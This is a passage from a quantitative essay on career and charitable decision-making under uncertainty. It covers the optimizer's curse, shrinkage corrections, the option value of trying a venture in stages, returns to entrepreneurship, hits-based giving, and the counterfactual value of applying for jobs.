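If someone compares several unbiased estimates and picks the option with the highest, that option will on average turn out worse than its estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006) named and analysed this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

To see why, let path i have a true value μᵢ and an estimate Vᵢ that is right on average. The true value here is the expected value a person would calculate with unlimited time and money, as *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* defines it. So the error in question is the error in the venture's 24.5, which has nothing to do with whether the venture ends up yielding 0 or 2,000. Call the truly best path b and the chosen one c. The chosen path has the highest estimate, so V_c is never less than V_b. The average of V_b is μ_b, and no path is truly worth more than μ_b. Therefore

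E[V_c] ≥ E[V_b] = μ_b ≥ E[μ_c].

On average, the estimate for the chosen path is at least as high as its true value, and it is higher whenever errors can make another path look better than the best one.

The best-looking path can seem much better than it is. Suppose ten paths are all worth exactly 10 units, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-looking path appears to be worth about 17.7 on average. This excess grows with the number of paths compared, from 0.85 standard deviations with three paths to about two with thirty, even though all the paths are worth the same.

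Real differences between the options reduce the curse, but only slowly. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options whose true values were equally spaced. When each option is better than the next by one standard deviation of the estimation error, the chooser picks the best one 73% of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations. The original paper gave 0.22 because of an error in the simulation, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007.

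The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the choice may still be sound. If every estimate is equally uncertain, the option with the highest one is still the best choice, and the chooser only needs to expect less from it. The choice can go wrong when some estimates are much more uncertain than others. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gave a made-up example of ten boxes of gold coins. One has a reliable label of 50. The other nine have labels that may be up to 19 coins too high or too low, and the highest of them says 60. All nine hold 45 coins, so someone who picks the box labeled 60 gets five fewer coins than the reliable box holds. Someone comparing a well-documented career with nine speculative ones faces much the same problem.

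### Correcting the estimate

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is what one would have believed about the option before estimating it. If the true values of comparable options follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation σ, and the errors follow one with mean 0 and standard deviation τ, the corrected value is

m + α(V − m), where α = 1 / (1 + (τ/σ)²).

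The weight α is close to 1 when the errors are small compared with the real differences, and close to 0 when they are large. In the ten-path example there are no real differences, so α is 0 and the estimate of 17.7 shrinks to 10. If the true values also had a standard deviation of 5, α would be one half and the estimate would shrink to about 13.9.

Suppose ventures like the founder's have true values averaging 5 units, with a standard deviation of 5, and the founder's estimate has a standard error of 10. Then α is 0.2 and the corrected value is 5 + 0.2 × 19.5 = 8.9, which is less than the steady post's 10. With a standard error of 5, the corrected value would be 14.75. In this example, the venture is the better option as long as the standard error is less than about 1.7 times the standard deviation of the true values.

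*The best cause will disappoint you*, by the blogger titotal, simulates the effect for charities. The true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives per million dollars around a mean of zero. The errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50 for 15 "grounded" charities and 200 for 15 "speculative" ones. Picking the highest estimate led to a speculative charity 93% of the time, and that choice was usually wrong. Ignoring the speculative charities saved nearly twice as many lives. The formula gives grounded estimates a weight of 0.8 and speculative ones 0.2, so a speculative charity needs an estimate four times as high to rank equally. With that correction, the simulated donor chose correctly between the best-looking charity of each type about 75% of the time, up from about 30%.

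This result depends on the assumption that true effects vary equally within both types. If speculative projects also differ four times as much in what they really achieve, the two weights are equal and the result no longer holds. People who favour speculative careers because their results vary enormously will want to argue that true effects do vary this much.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used this kind of correction in a 2011 essay arguing that people shouldn't take explicit estimates of expected value literally, even unbiased ones. Bigger claims are usually rougher, and a rough claim deserves little weight against the prior. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, and every estimate has a standard error as large as itself. An estimate of 10 then shrinks to 5, but larger estimates end up even lower, with 100 shrinking to about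 1 and 1,000 to 0.1.

### When the tails are heavy

That last result depends on the bell curve. Under a normal prior like Karnofsky's, a path worth 1,000 units lies 100 standard deviations from the mean, which is so unlikely that even good evidence could hardly make anyone believe in it. If true values are lognormal, and errors multiply the true value instead of adding to it, the same formula applies to the logarithms. When α is one half, a path that looks 100 times as good as a typical one is probably about ten times as good, and one that looks 10,000 times as good is probably about 100 times as good. The discount grows with the estimate, but paths with higher estimates are still likely to be better.

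Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa proved a more general theorem in 2023. They treated an estimate as the sum of a true value and an independent error, and worked out the expected true value as the estimate grows without limit. If the true values have a heavy tail and the errors a thin one, the expected true value also grows without limit. If the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than the true values, it falls back to the average of all the options, which is what one would expect without any estimate. This happens because, with heavy tails, an extreme sum nearly always comes from one extreme term, which is more likely to be the one with the heavier tail.

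An invented example shows what "sufficiently" means. Suppose a path that appears to be worth 2,000 units is equally likely to be that good or to be an ordinary path, worth next to nothing and hugely overestimated. Above 2,000 units, the tails of true value and estimation error both follow power laws. The table gives the expected true value in three cases.

| Estimate | True values have the heavier tail (index 1.5, errors 3) | Errors have a somewhat heavier tail (index 1.5, true values 2) | Errors have a much heavier tail (index 1.5, true values 3) |
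|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 20,000 | 19,400 | 4,800 | 610 |
| 200,000 | 199,800 | 18,200 | 200 |

In the middle case, the estimate of 200,000 is wrong ten times out of eleven, but the path is still far better in expectation than one with an estimate of 2,000. For power laws, a very high estimate stops raising the expected value only when the errors' tail index is more than 1 below that of the true values.

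Nobody has good data on how often career estimates are wrong by a very large amount, and my guess would be worth little. But the way errors affect estimates suggests that very large ones tend to be too high.

A mistaken assumption can inflate the estimated value of a path without limit, even though the path can't do more good than solving the whole problem would. For more modest claims in fields with good records, the true values may well have a heavier tail than the errors in the estimates.

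### Replies to the correction

In principle, estimates adjusted for the optimizer's curse don't suffer from it, though one commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that they must, because they are still estimates. If an estimate already averages over everything a person believes, including her doubts about her own calculation, and those beliefs are accurate, then picking the option with the highest estimate brings no disappointment on average. Ex ante value in the strict sense is such an estimate. The curse affects rough calculations that people treat as ex ante values.

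The practical objections are harder to answer. titotal points out that nobody ever sees the true effects of charities, only estimates, so it is hard to tell how much of the spread is real and how much is error. Estimates for similar options often share mistakes. An error that raises all of them equally leaves their order unchanged and adds nothing to the curse, so a correction that ignores shared errors is too large. Analysts may also have already checked the leading options and removed some of the errors that favored them. A badly chosen correction could do more harm than the curse.

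For these reasons, GiveWell makes no general correction and relies on close scrutiny instead. It does discount particular results it distrusts. For example, it multiplies the estimated benefit of deworming children by 0.13, because the evidence that deworming raises later income comes almost entirely from follow-ups to a single experiment. titotal isn't fully convinced, because equal scrutiny can still leave one charity far more uncertain than another, and the more uncertain one then keeps its advantage.

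A reader of *The best cause will disappoint you* prefers what GiveWell's followers call cluster thinking, which means weighing several separate lines of argument and letting none of them dominate, instead of multiplying a single chain of numbers and then correcting the product. This limits the damage from any one bad number, but it also makes it harder for an exceptional option to stand out, which is a real drawback if a few paths are much better than the rest. Giving up numbers altogether doesn't help, because a person who ranks careers by gut feeling is still picking the highest of several error-prone judgements.

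### Rules of thumb

A person can accept expected value as the standard for a good choice without calculating it. Philosophers call the standard a criterion of rightness and the method of choosing a decision procedure, and the best procedure may be very different from the criterion. 80,000 Hours says that little of its work involves explicit estimates of the impact of careers. It relies on proxies, such as how important, neglected and tractable a problem is, and asks only that a proxy reflect both the value of the outcomes and their likelihood.

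One of 80,000 Hours' rules is to compare paths by how good they would be if things went really well, which *Be more ambitious* defines as the top 5% or 10% of possible outcomes. It advises people first to change or rule out any path that might do serious harm to the world or to themselves, and then to seriously consider the one with the best upside.

The rule has a simple relation to expected value. Let U be the average value of the best 10% of outcomes, and s the share of the expected value that they supply. Then

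expected value = 0.10 × U / s.

If s is about the same for every path, ranking paths by U gives the same order as ranking them by expected value. The values of s are roughly equal when all the options are long shots, which get most of their value from their best outcomes. A person choosing between two start-ups, or between two ambitious research programmes, can probably rank them by U safely.

Comparing only the best 10% of outcomes works badly when one option is a long shot and the other is safe. The venture's best 10% average 245 units and account for all of its expected value, while the steady post's best 10% average 10 units and account for a tenth of its expected value. Both this rule and expected value favour the venture, but the rule makes it look 24.5 times as good when it is only 2.45 times as good. If the chance of the big success were 0.1%, the venture's expected value would be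 6.5 and the steady post would be the better choice, but the rule would still favour the venture because its best 10% would average 65. Against a sure 10 units, the rule favours any path whose best 10% average more than 10, even if its expected value is little more than 1. Correcting this means multiplying the upside by its probability and adding what the other 90% of outcomes contribute, which is the same as calculating expected value.

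The rule can also undervalue the venture. Nine in ten successes are worth 50 units, so someone who imagines the venture going well will probably picture one of those. At a 10% chance of success, that gives an estimate of 5 units, and the steady post seems better because they left out the outcome worth 2,000.

The upside is usually the part of an estimate with the least evidence behind it, so picking the path with the highest estimated upside is prone to the optimizer's curse. 80,000 Hours itself lists this first among the reasons against aiming high. Suppose ten ventures each have a 10% chance of a payoff of 80 units and no value otherwise, so each is worth 8. If a person's guesses about the payoffs have a standard error of 40, the best-looking venture will appear on average to have a payoff of about 142. Even after multiplying by 10%, she will value it at about 14 and leave a steady job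 worth 10 for a path worth 8.

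## Trying a path in stages and keeping the option to quit

The comparisons so far treat the venture as one bet that takes up a whole career. Most founders can quit if things go badly, and this option makes the venture more valuable even if its odds of success stay the same.

Suppose the steady post does 1 unit of good a period for ten periods, which makes up its total of 10. The venture's successes take all ten periods to produce their 50 or 2,000 units, but a failure shows after one period. The founder can then take the steady post for the other nine. Failing is now worth 9 units instead of 0, and the venture's expected value is

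0.90 × 9 + 0.09 × 50 + 0.01 × 2,000 = 8.1 + 4.5 + 20 = 32.6.

The option to quit adds 8.1 units and makes the choice depend much less on the 1% chance of a big success and its value of 2,000. If the big success is impossible and its 1% goes to failure, the venture is worth 0.91 × 9 + 0.09 × 50, or about 12.7, which is still more than 10. Without the option it would be worth 4.5. With the option, a chance of about 2.4% of getting the 50 units would be enough, because trying and then quitting is worth one unit less than not trying, while a success is worth 41 more than quitting.

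It is better to try early. If the founder spends five periods in the steady job first, a success yields only half as much because half the time is left. The whole plan is then worth 5 + 12.25 + 3.6, or about 20.9 units, compared with 32.6 for starting at once. Waiting makes sense only if the years in the steady job improve her odds a lot.

80,000 Hours gives Bill Gates as an example of a founder who kept a way back. He could have returned to Harvard if Microsoft had failed, so starting it was much less risky than it seemed.

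### Which path to try first

A person with several uncertain paths also has to decide on an order. The economist Martin Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved a simple version of this problem. Each path is a closed box with an unknown reward x. Opening it costs c, and after any number of boxes the person stops and keeps the best reward found. Weitzman gives every box a reservation value z, defined by

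c = E[max(x − z, 0)].

The right-hand side is the expected gain above z. Someone with a sure option worth z would therefore be indifferent between trying the path and skipping it. The best policy is to try paths in descending order of z and stop once the best result so far exceeds the z of every untried path.

Suppose two paths each cost 2 units to try. Path A is equally likely to be worth 10 or 20 units, so its mean is 15. Path B has a 20% chance of being worth 50 and is otherwise worth nothing, so its mean is 10. For A, 0.5 × (20 − z) = 2 gives z = 16. For B, 0.2 × (50 − z) = 2 gives z = 40, so B should come first despite its lower mean.

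Someone who starts with A will go on to try B whatever A pays, because even if A pays 20, trying B has an expected gain of 0.2 × 30 = 6 and costs 2. She therefore pays for both tries, and the plan is worth 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 15 − 4 = 18. If she starts with B, she can stop after one try if it succeeds, so the plan is worth 18.4. If B's chance of success were 30%, the two paths would have equal means, B's z would rise to 43.3, and the advantage of starting with B would grow to 0.6.

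The reservation value does not depend on how bad the results below z are, because the person can walk away from them. For a path that yields a reward R with probability p and nothing otherwise, it is R − c/p. Among such paths with the same expected net gain, the person should first try the one with the smallest chance of success.

Trying the venture takes one period and gives up a tenth of the steady post's total yield. The venture's reservation value is about 183 units, so the steady post would have to be 18 times as good before the venture was no longer worth trying for a period. Without the 2,000-unit payoff, the reservation value falls to about 25. The rule therefore depends heavily on the largest payoffs, where estimates are least reliable, though a short trial also limits the loss from a bad estimate.

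Getting the order right can add little value. In Weitzman's example, a firm can develop two rival technologies, one fairly safe and one a long shot. Starting with the long shot is worth 56.3, and starting with the safe one is worth 55.9. But if the firm can develop only one, the safe technology is worth 55.5 and the long shot 19.7. Path A is likewise worth more than path B, 13 against 8, when there is time for only one. A person who expects to make one serious attempt in a lifetime should compare expected values rather than use the rule.

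Weitzman lists other conditions that careers often don't meet. The old option must stay open, the searcher must be risk-neutral and have no deadline, and results on one path must reveal nothing about the others. Adam (1999), in *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative*, proved that a reservation rule is still optimal for many kinds of learning. Rewards that arrive during the search can also change the order in which to try paths. It may be best to start with a modest, low-risk project that provides some benefit while the searcher looks for something better, much as people keep a day job.

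Trying a job can also end the search altogether, through burnout or a ruined reputation. Weitzman models this as a single machine that digs gold mines one at a time and may break down for good after each one. The best order is by gold per unit of breakdown risk, highest first. A job that does 20 units of good with a 20% risk of ending a career scores 100, and one that does 5 units with a 2% risk scores 250, so the safer job should come first.

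### Start-ups as experiments

Venture capital firms, which invest in young companies, have built their business around the option to stop funding a company early. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014) explain why in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, using the example of a project that costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000. Its expected value is −$10, so nobody should fund it outright. Suppose the investor can first run a test. The project has a 10% chance of passing and, if it passes, a 10% chance of success. The overall chance of success is still 1%, but the investor spends the $110 only if the project passes, when its expected value is $890 after that cost. A 10% chance of gaining $890 is worth $89, so the test is worth running if it costs less than that.

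Investors follow this logic by paying in rounds, each tied to a milestone that should settle a particular doubt. Kerr and colleagues studied American start-ups that received their first early-stage money between 1985 and 2009. About 55% ended at a loss, while the 6% that returned more than five times the investment produced about half of all gross returns. These shares depend on assumptions about companies sold at undisclosed prices, but a wide range of assumptions gave similar results. The investors' own initial ratings hardly predicted which companies would do well, which makes the later rounds more valuable.

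In another comparison, 75% of the companies that venture capital firms backed between 1986 and 1997 had closed by 2007, against 66% of similar companies without backing. But the surviving backed companies together employed 3.6 times as many people as all the backed companies had at the start, while the survivors without backing employed only two-thirds as many as their whole group had. Investors pick promising companies and also help them, so the differences between the groups don't measure the effect of staging.

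Staging works where tests are cheap. Kerr and colleagues report that a software company that once cost $5 million to set up could later start for under $50,000. Renewable energy production requires building a large plant before anyone knows whether it will be profitable, and venture investors mostly withdrew from the field after losing money. Staging also adds the risk that a sound project will fail because money is scarce when it needs its next round of funding.

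### What founders can go back to

The figure of 8.1 units is based on the assumption that a failed founder returns to the steady post at full value. Economists have measured this for pay, though nobody has for the good a person does. Manso (2016) argued in *Experimentation and the Returns to Entrepreneurship* that earlier studies had underrated self-employment by ignoring the value of experimenting. Those studies used founders' earnings at a single moment, which leaves out what people earn after they give up.

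Manso used a survey that has followed young Americans since 1979. According to Nordic Business Forum's *How Safe Is Entrepreneur's Livelihood If Failing in Business?*, the sample covered 5,415 people from 1980 to 2012, and almost 52% of spells of self-employment lasted less than two years. People who failed earned almost as much when they returned to employment as similar people who had never left, and successful founders earned about 10% more than comparable employees. Over a lifetime, people who had been self-employed earned slightly more, and InvestmentNews' *Who is wealthier — entrepreneurs or salaried workers?* adds that their earnings were only slightly more variable. It also notes that the data don't separate people opening a corner shop from people hoping to build the next Uber.

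Belgian data are less encouraging. Mahieu, Melillo and Thompson (2022), in *The long-term consequences of entrepreneurship*, compared 16,542 founders who returned to employment with matched employees who had stayed. Five years after returning, the founders earned 27% less. About 60% of the gap came from shorter hours, which Mahieu and colleagues attribute to the founders' preference for flexibility, and 40% from lower wage rates, which they attribute to employers' doubts. If the founder's later work also did 27% less good, the venture without its 2,000-unit payoff would be worth about 10.5 units, barely more than the steady post.

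The loss probably depends on what a person gives up. *The Role of Human Capital Specificity in Entrepreneurship* (Gyetvai and Tan, 2024) found, in Portuguese data for 1985 to 2020, that founders who returned to employment earned 3.7% more on average than similar people who had never left. Those whose wages had been on a low path gained 7.7%, while those on a high path lost 6.1%, and losses were larger for people who had run their firms longer. Running a business teaches skills that only partly carry over to a job, and someone with a fast-rising salary misses more training while away.

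Having been self-employed can also hurt a person's reputation with employers, at least in some jobs. For *Is Self-Employment a Career Trap?*, Asanov and Mavlikeeva (2026) sent Russian employers more than 8,000 fictitious CVs, randomly varying whether the applicant had been self-employed or had worked for a company. The self-employed applicants got fewer replies, with 28% fewer for associate professionals, the level below managers and full professionals. Differences in ability can't explain the gap, because the CVs were otherwise identical.

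Before people leave a job to try a new path, they can arrange a way back to it. Mahieu and colleagues excluded founders who returned to their old employer, partly because earlier research had found that these founders faced no wage penalty. A leave of absence may therefore be worth more than simply believing that one could find another job.

### Scientists who can afford to fail

A scientist can abandon a line of research without leaving science, if the funder allows it. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared two American funders of biomedical research. The private Howard Hughes Medical Institute funds scientists for years at a time, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction. The government's National Institutes of Health pays for defined projects, reviews them after short periods and is much less forgiving when they fail.

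Azoulay and colleagues compared changes in the output of Hughes investigators with changes in the output of similarly accomplished government-funded scientists, weighted so that the two groups had similar earlier records. Hughes investigators produced 39% more papers than expected, and 96% more papers among the most cited 1%. They also published 35% more papers that did worse than their own least-cited earlier work. The increase in both hits and flops suggests that they took bigger risks. But a Hughes appointment brings money and prestige as well as patience, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

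The result is compatible with venture capital firms' practice of closing weak companies quickly if people keep their livelihood when their project ends. Kerr and colleagues describe this combination as tolerating failure in the short term and rewarding success in the long term.

### Slow signals and reluctance to quit

Each extra period it takes for failure to show lowers the venture's expected value by 0.9 units. This hardly matters if the 2,000 is included, but without it the venture is worth less than the steady post if failure takes four periods to show. Many attempts to do good take longer than that to reveal failure. A software company sees its sales every week, while a charity may need a trial lasting years to learn whether it helps anyone, and its donors may keep giving either way.

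An ambiguous signal can reduce the expected payoff more than a slow one. Suppose the 50-unit success is visible after one period, but the 2,000-unit success still looks like failure then. A founder who quits at the first bad sign gets 12.7 units on average, and one who never quits gets 24.5. After a bad first period, the chance of the big success is 0.01 / 0.91, or 1.1%, so staying is worth about 22 units, compared with 9 for going back. She should stay until that chance falls below 0.45%. Quitting at the first bad sign is a mistake when most of the value lies in rare successes that start slowly.

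The same reasoning gives a founder who doesn't want to stop an excuse that always seems to apply. *Delusions of Grandeur and Their Benefits (and Hazards)* (2026) presents a model in which optimism matters because it keeps people going after bad results, which can help or hurt them. Gyetvai and Tan found that Portuguese firms typically closed after several years of falling sales, which means many founders were slow to learn or slow to act on what they had learned. Mahieu and colleagues suggest a third possibility, that founders keep going because they have discovered how little employers would pay them.

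Large companies also have trouble stopping projects, since managers' careers depend on them and head office can usually find more money. Venture capital firms often bring new investors into each round, so that someone who didn't make the original decision judges the results. A founder can copy this by writing down in advance what result would make her stop and asking someone with no stake in the venture to check.

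Kerr and colleagues cite research showing that organisations unable to end failing projects choose safer ones to begin with. Individuals who can't quit should do the same. A founder who knows she won't quit should value the venture at 24.5 units. If she also doesn't believe in the 2,000-unit payoff, she should value it at 4.5 and take the steady post.

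## Many people taking the same gamble

Each of the thousand founders in the earlier example will probably achieve nothing, but if their results are independent, the group will almost certainly achieve more than a thousand people in steady posts. The founders' expected total is 24,500 units, with a standard deviation of about 6,300, against 10,000 for the steady posts. Ten founders are expected to achieve 2,000 units each, and the total falls below 10,000 only when far fewer do. Four such successes are always enough in practice, three usually are, and the chance of two or fewer is 0.27%. Including the cases where three are not enough, the founders achieve more than the people in steady posts 99.6% of the time.

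| People who try the venture | Chance of at least one 2,000-unit success | Chance that they beat the same number of steady posts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 15% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 299 | 95% | 94% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 99.6% |

If each person has an independent 1% chance of a big success, a group needs at least 299 members to have a 95% chance of at least one, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. Pooling therefore reduces the risk slowly, and ten founders together do better than ten people in steady jobs only about one time in seven.

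None of this raises any single founder's chances. A risk-neutral person should choose the venture whether or not anyone else does. The group matters to a person who is risk-averse about the total amount of good done. Take someone who values the total at its square root. Acting alone, she scored the steady post at 3.2 and the venture at 1.1. If 999 other people are already doing 10 units each, the steady post brings the total to 10,000, which scores 100, while the venture scores about 100.07 on average. One more failure hardly dents a total that large, so she now prefers the venture. (Someone who is risk-averse about her own contribution will still prefer the steady post, and a community of such people gives up a great deal of expected good.)

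The argument also requires payoffs to have a finite average. If the tail index is 1 or below, the average result doesn't converge to a fixed value, however many people take the gamble.

### When the gambles fail together

These numbers depend mostly on the ventures succeeding or failing independently. Suppose instead that all thousand apply the same untested idea, which either works everywhere or fails everywhere. The group then has a 90% chance of getting nothing, a 9% chance of 50,000 units and a 1% chance of 2 million. Its expected total is still 24,500, but it beats the steady posts only 10% of the time, the same as a single founder.

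Real ventures will mostly fall between these cases. If each result has standard deviation σ, and any two results have correlation ρ, the average of n results has a standard deviation of

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

As the group grows, the second term under the root shrinks but the first stays the same, so even a small correlation can undermine the portfolio argument. Suppose the ventures rely on a shared theory that has an even chance of being true. If it is true, each founder has an 18% chance of 50 units and a 2% chance of 2,000. If it is false, nobody achieves anything. Each venture's overall odds are unchanged, and its expected value is still 24.5 units. The correlation between any two ventures is only 0.015, too small to notice in a few dozen results. Yet a group of any size now has at most an even chance of beating the steady posts, because there is an even chance that the theory is false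 and every venture fails.

One advantage of shared luck is that later founders can learn from earlier ones. If founders who hold this theory start one after another and the first seven fail, the chance that the theory is true falls from 50% to about 17%. The eighth founder's venture is then worth about 8.5 units, and she should take the steady post. If one of the first seven succeeds, the theory must be true and the venture is worth 49 units to every later founder. Provided people hear about failures, a community can do what a single founder does when she tries a path for one period and keeps the option to quit.

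Errors in the estimated chance of success are probably the most important thing that ventures share, because pooling protects people against bad luck but not against a wrong estimate they all believed. A thousand people who read the same careers advice may all start from the same 1% estimate. If the true chance is 0.1%, each venture is worth 6.5 units and the expected total is 6,500, well short of the 10,000 from steady posts. The group's size then makes it nearly certain that the venture is the worse choice.

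### Hits-based giving

A charitable funder can back many long shots at once, which one worker can't do. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, announced that it would support work more than 90% likely to fail if the expected value was high enough. It called this approach hits-based giving, by analogy with businesses in which a few enormous successes pay for many failures.

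Coefficient Giving's current account of the policy, *Hits-Based Giving*, compares two grants of $1 million. One is certain to prevent 500 early deaths, and the other has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. Coefficient Giving regards them as equally good because each prevents 500 deaths in expectation. Someone who could make only one grant might well find that hard to accept. Twenty independent risky grants would prevent 10,000 deaths in expectation, the same as twenty safe ones, and the chance of achieving nothing would fall to 12%. Coefficient Giving has made more than 6,000 grants since 2014, worth over $8 billion. If each had only a 1% chance of being a hit, and the grants were independent, it could expect about 60 hits, with a standard deviation of about eight.

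So far this shows that a large funder can take long shots, but not that long shots are better. The case that they are better is mostly that other funders avoid them. Governments have to justify spending to voters and companies have to satisfy shareholders, so an idea with strong evidence and wide appeal probably has money already, while a strange one may not. Coefficient Giving also points to past successes. The Rockefeller Foundation's support for agricultural research set off the Green Revolution, which people credit with saving about a billion lives, and Katharine McCormick paid for the research behind the contraceptive pill when hardly anyone else would. Coefficient Giving argues that a portfolio with one such success and many failures would still have done very well.

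Whether hits-based giving works depends partly on how many grants fail, and a list of famous successes leaves the failures out. Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, proposed a study to count them and offered $1,500 to whoever carried it out. Coefficient Giving does name some of its own hits and misses. It began funding David Baker's laboratory in 2017, when few others would back machine learning for protein design, and Baker shared a Nobel Prize in 2024. It also backed campaigns that won cage-free commitments from over 2,700 food companies. Among the misses, its funding for gene drives against malaria has advanced the science but not yet saved lives, and most of the pandemic funding that its grantees lobbied for never came. These cases make hits-based giving look plausible, but they are a selection, so they can't be used to estimate its hit rate.

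Coefficient Giving is also more cautious than the slogan suggests. It expects some grants to achieve nothing, many to do about as well as it predicted, and a few to account for a disproportionate share of the good, which is a much less extreme spread of outcomes than the venture's. It suspects that its estimates are more often too high than too low, and treats this as a practical reason to lean towards safer grants even when a risky one has a higher estimated value. A few specialists choose most of the grants in each field, so errors of judgement are likely to be correlated across grants. To limit this, staff forecast each grant's odds of success and check the forecasts later. A funder that makes hundreds of grants a year can learn from these checks much faster than a founder who tries twice in a lifetime.

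The comparison with venture capital has limits too. A comment on *High-risk high-reward philanthropy* points out that a failed company is rarely worth less than zero to its shareholders, while a charitable project can leave the world worse off.

### Chasing the same prize

Up to here each success has added its full value to the total. Often it won't. Suppose the 2,000 units come from solving one particular problem, so that a second solution adds nothing, while the smaller 50-unit successes still add up. If n founders are already trying, one more adds

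4.5 + 20 × 0.99ⁿ

units in expectation, because her big success counts only if all the others miss. This is more than the steady post's 10 units for the first 129 founders and less for everyone after that. With 129 founders the group can expect about 2,030 units, some 740 more than they would produce in steady posts. With a thousand, it can expect about 6,500 units, 3,500 less than in steady posts.

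A funder can stop after 129 grants, but founders who decide separately have no such stopping point. A founder who ignores the others still values the venture at 24.5 units and goes ahead. Even one who knows about the others may go wrong if she credits herself with an equal share of what the group achieves. That share stays above 10 units, the value of a steady post, until about 353 people are trying. By then the group does no more good than it would have done in steady posts, because the other 224 attempts have cancelled the gain from having the best 129 people try.

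The same thing can happen when people apply for a fixed number of jobs, and this is how most people actually enter a career.

### What an applicant adds

Job applicants often reason that if they withdrew, the employer would hire someone about as good, because plenty of good people have already applied. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) finds that whether this is true depends on how ability is distributed among the applicants.

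Suppose employers have K posts, N people apply, and the employers can tell exactly how good everyone is and hire the best K. A new applicant who misses out changes nothing. If she gets a post, she takes the place of the weakest person who would otherwise have been hired, and her counterfactual value is the gap between them. Call the average gap g. Someone with no idea where she ranks has a K/N chance of a post, so the expected value to the world of her applying is (K/N) × g.

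Trying also costs something. A person who leaves her job to retrain and apply gives up the good she would have done in the meantime, including any donations from her salary. If that cost is c, it is worth trying when her chance of success p satisfies

p × g > c, so the break-even chance is c / g.

Suppose she gives up one unit, the value of a year in the steady post, and a success would add 40 units. Then a 2.5% chance of success is enough, so it can be reasonable to try something that fails 39 times out of 40. If she can apply for 20 posts in that year, she needs about a 1 in 800 chance at each.

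If the odds per application never changed, how long she could afford to search would not affect this threshold, because every month of searching would be worthwhile or none would. But the posts resemble each other, so someone ten employers have turned down should expect less from the eleventh, and the chance of at least one offer is lower than it would be if the outcomes were independent.

Most people misjudge the size of g because they are tempted to count everything they would do in the job. The table gives g for 100 posts and two kinds of applicant pool, a thin-tailed one that is exponential and a heavy-tailed one that is Pareto with a tail index of 1.5. In both pools, the average applicant would do 10 more units of good in one of the posts than in her present job.

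| Applicants for 100 posts | Average hire, thin tail | Gap to the person displaced, thin tail | Average hire, heavy tail | Gap to the person displaced, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 17 | 10 | 16 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 33 | 10 | 46 | 31 |
| 10,000 | 56 | 10 | 215 | 144 |

With the thin tail, a larger crowd means better hires, but the people they displace are better too, so the gap between them stays at 10 units. This is specific to the exponential distribution, where cases above any threshold exceed it by the same amount on average. With the heavy tail, cases above a threshold average three times the threshold, so the gap is always two-thirds of what the average hire achieves, and it widens as competition increases. Getting one of 100 posts against 10,000 rivals is then good evidence of being exceptional. But the chance of getting in shrinks as the crowd grows, so the expected value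 of applying falls from 5 units to 0.1 across the thin-tailed rows, and from 5.3 to 1.4 across the heavy-tailed ones.

### How many people should apply

For the field as a whole, one more applicant is worthwhile as long as (K/N) × g is greater than c. If each attempt again costs one unit, the best number of applicants for the 100 posts is 1,000 in the thin-tailed pool and about 29,600 in the heavy-tailed pool, even though the average applicant is equally good in both. An adviser who encourages 20,000 people to apply is doing a lot of good in the heavy-tailed pool but wasting most of their effort in the thin-tailed one.

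Applicants would stop applying at these same numbers if they cared only about the total good, knew the shape of the pool and counted only their own gap. Two common departures from these conditions lead too many people to apply.

If applicants count the whole value of the job instead of the gap, they will keep applying until there are about 4,900 in the thin-tailed pool and 100,000 in the heavy-tailed one. At that point, as with the 353 founders, the total cost of the attempts equals the value of everything the 100 people hired will achieve.

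The other departure is that applicants may underestimate what trying costs the field. An applicant might enjoy the year off, hope for a more interesting job, or give little thought to the donations she has stopped making. If applicants count only half of the true cost, their number doubles in the thin-tailed pool. In the heavy-tailed pool it rises eightfold, to about 237,000, because the value of an extra applicant falls so slowly as the pool grows. A heavy tail therefore justifies a very large pool but also makes it easy to overshoot. Too few people may apply if the work means a large pay cut, because much of what an applicant gives up is no loss to the cause, and the cut may keep out people the field would like to have.

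These figures come from invented inputs and would change a great deal with different ones. The tail index matters most, and hardly anyone has tried to measure it for applicants.

### Doubts about the contest

The model assumes employers know exactly how good each applicant will be, but real employers have only forecasts, which vary less than results. In the earlier lognormal example, output had s = 2 and the forecasts had s = 1. If employers hired the best 1% of applicants and could see their output in advance, the gap between the average hire and the person displaced would be 23 times what an average applicant produces. If they could see only the forecasts, the gap would be about three times. For cooks, whose output roughly follows a bell curve, it is about a tenth of an average cook's output. So applicants can be replaceable even in a field where a few people achieve a hundred times as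 much as their colleagues, if nobody can identify those few at the interview.

The model also assumes that rejected people go back to what they were doing before. Some will instead take another post in the same field and displace someone there. The applicant's real contribution is then the whole chain of changes, which may be much more than the first gap. In a field with more openings than good candidates, the chain ends when someone fills a post that would have stayed empty. The number of posts may not be fixed either, because an employer who meets two excellent candidates may find money for both, and a person who starts an organisation creates posts. A failed attempt may also leave a person with useful skills. All of these effects make applying more valuable than the table suggests.

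The averages above are for a random applicant, so someone with strong evidence of being unusually good should use a higher chance of success and a bigger gap. Evidence that is easy to get is best, such as the results of applying for a few posts before leaving a job, or a funder's response to a request for a grant to cover the move, with a refusal taken as a bad sign.

### Competing for a post or giving money

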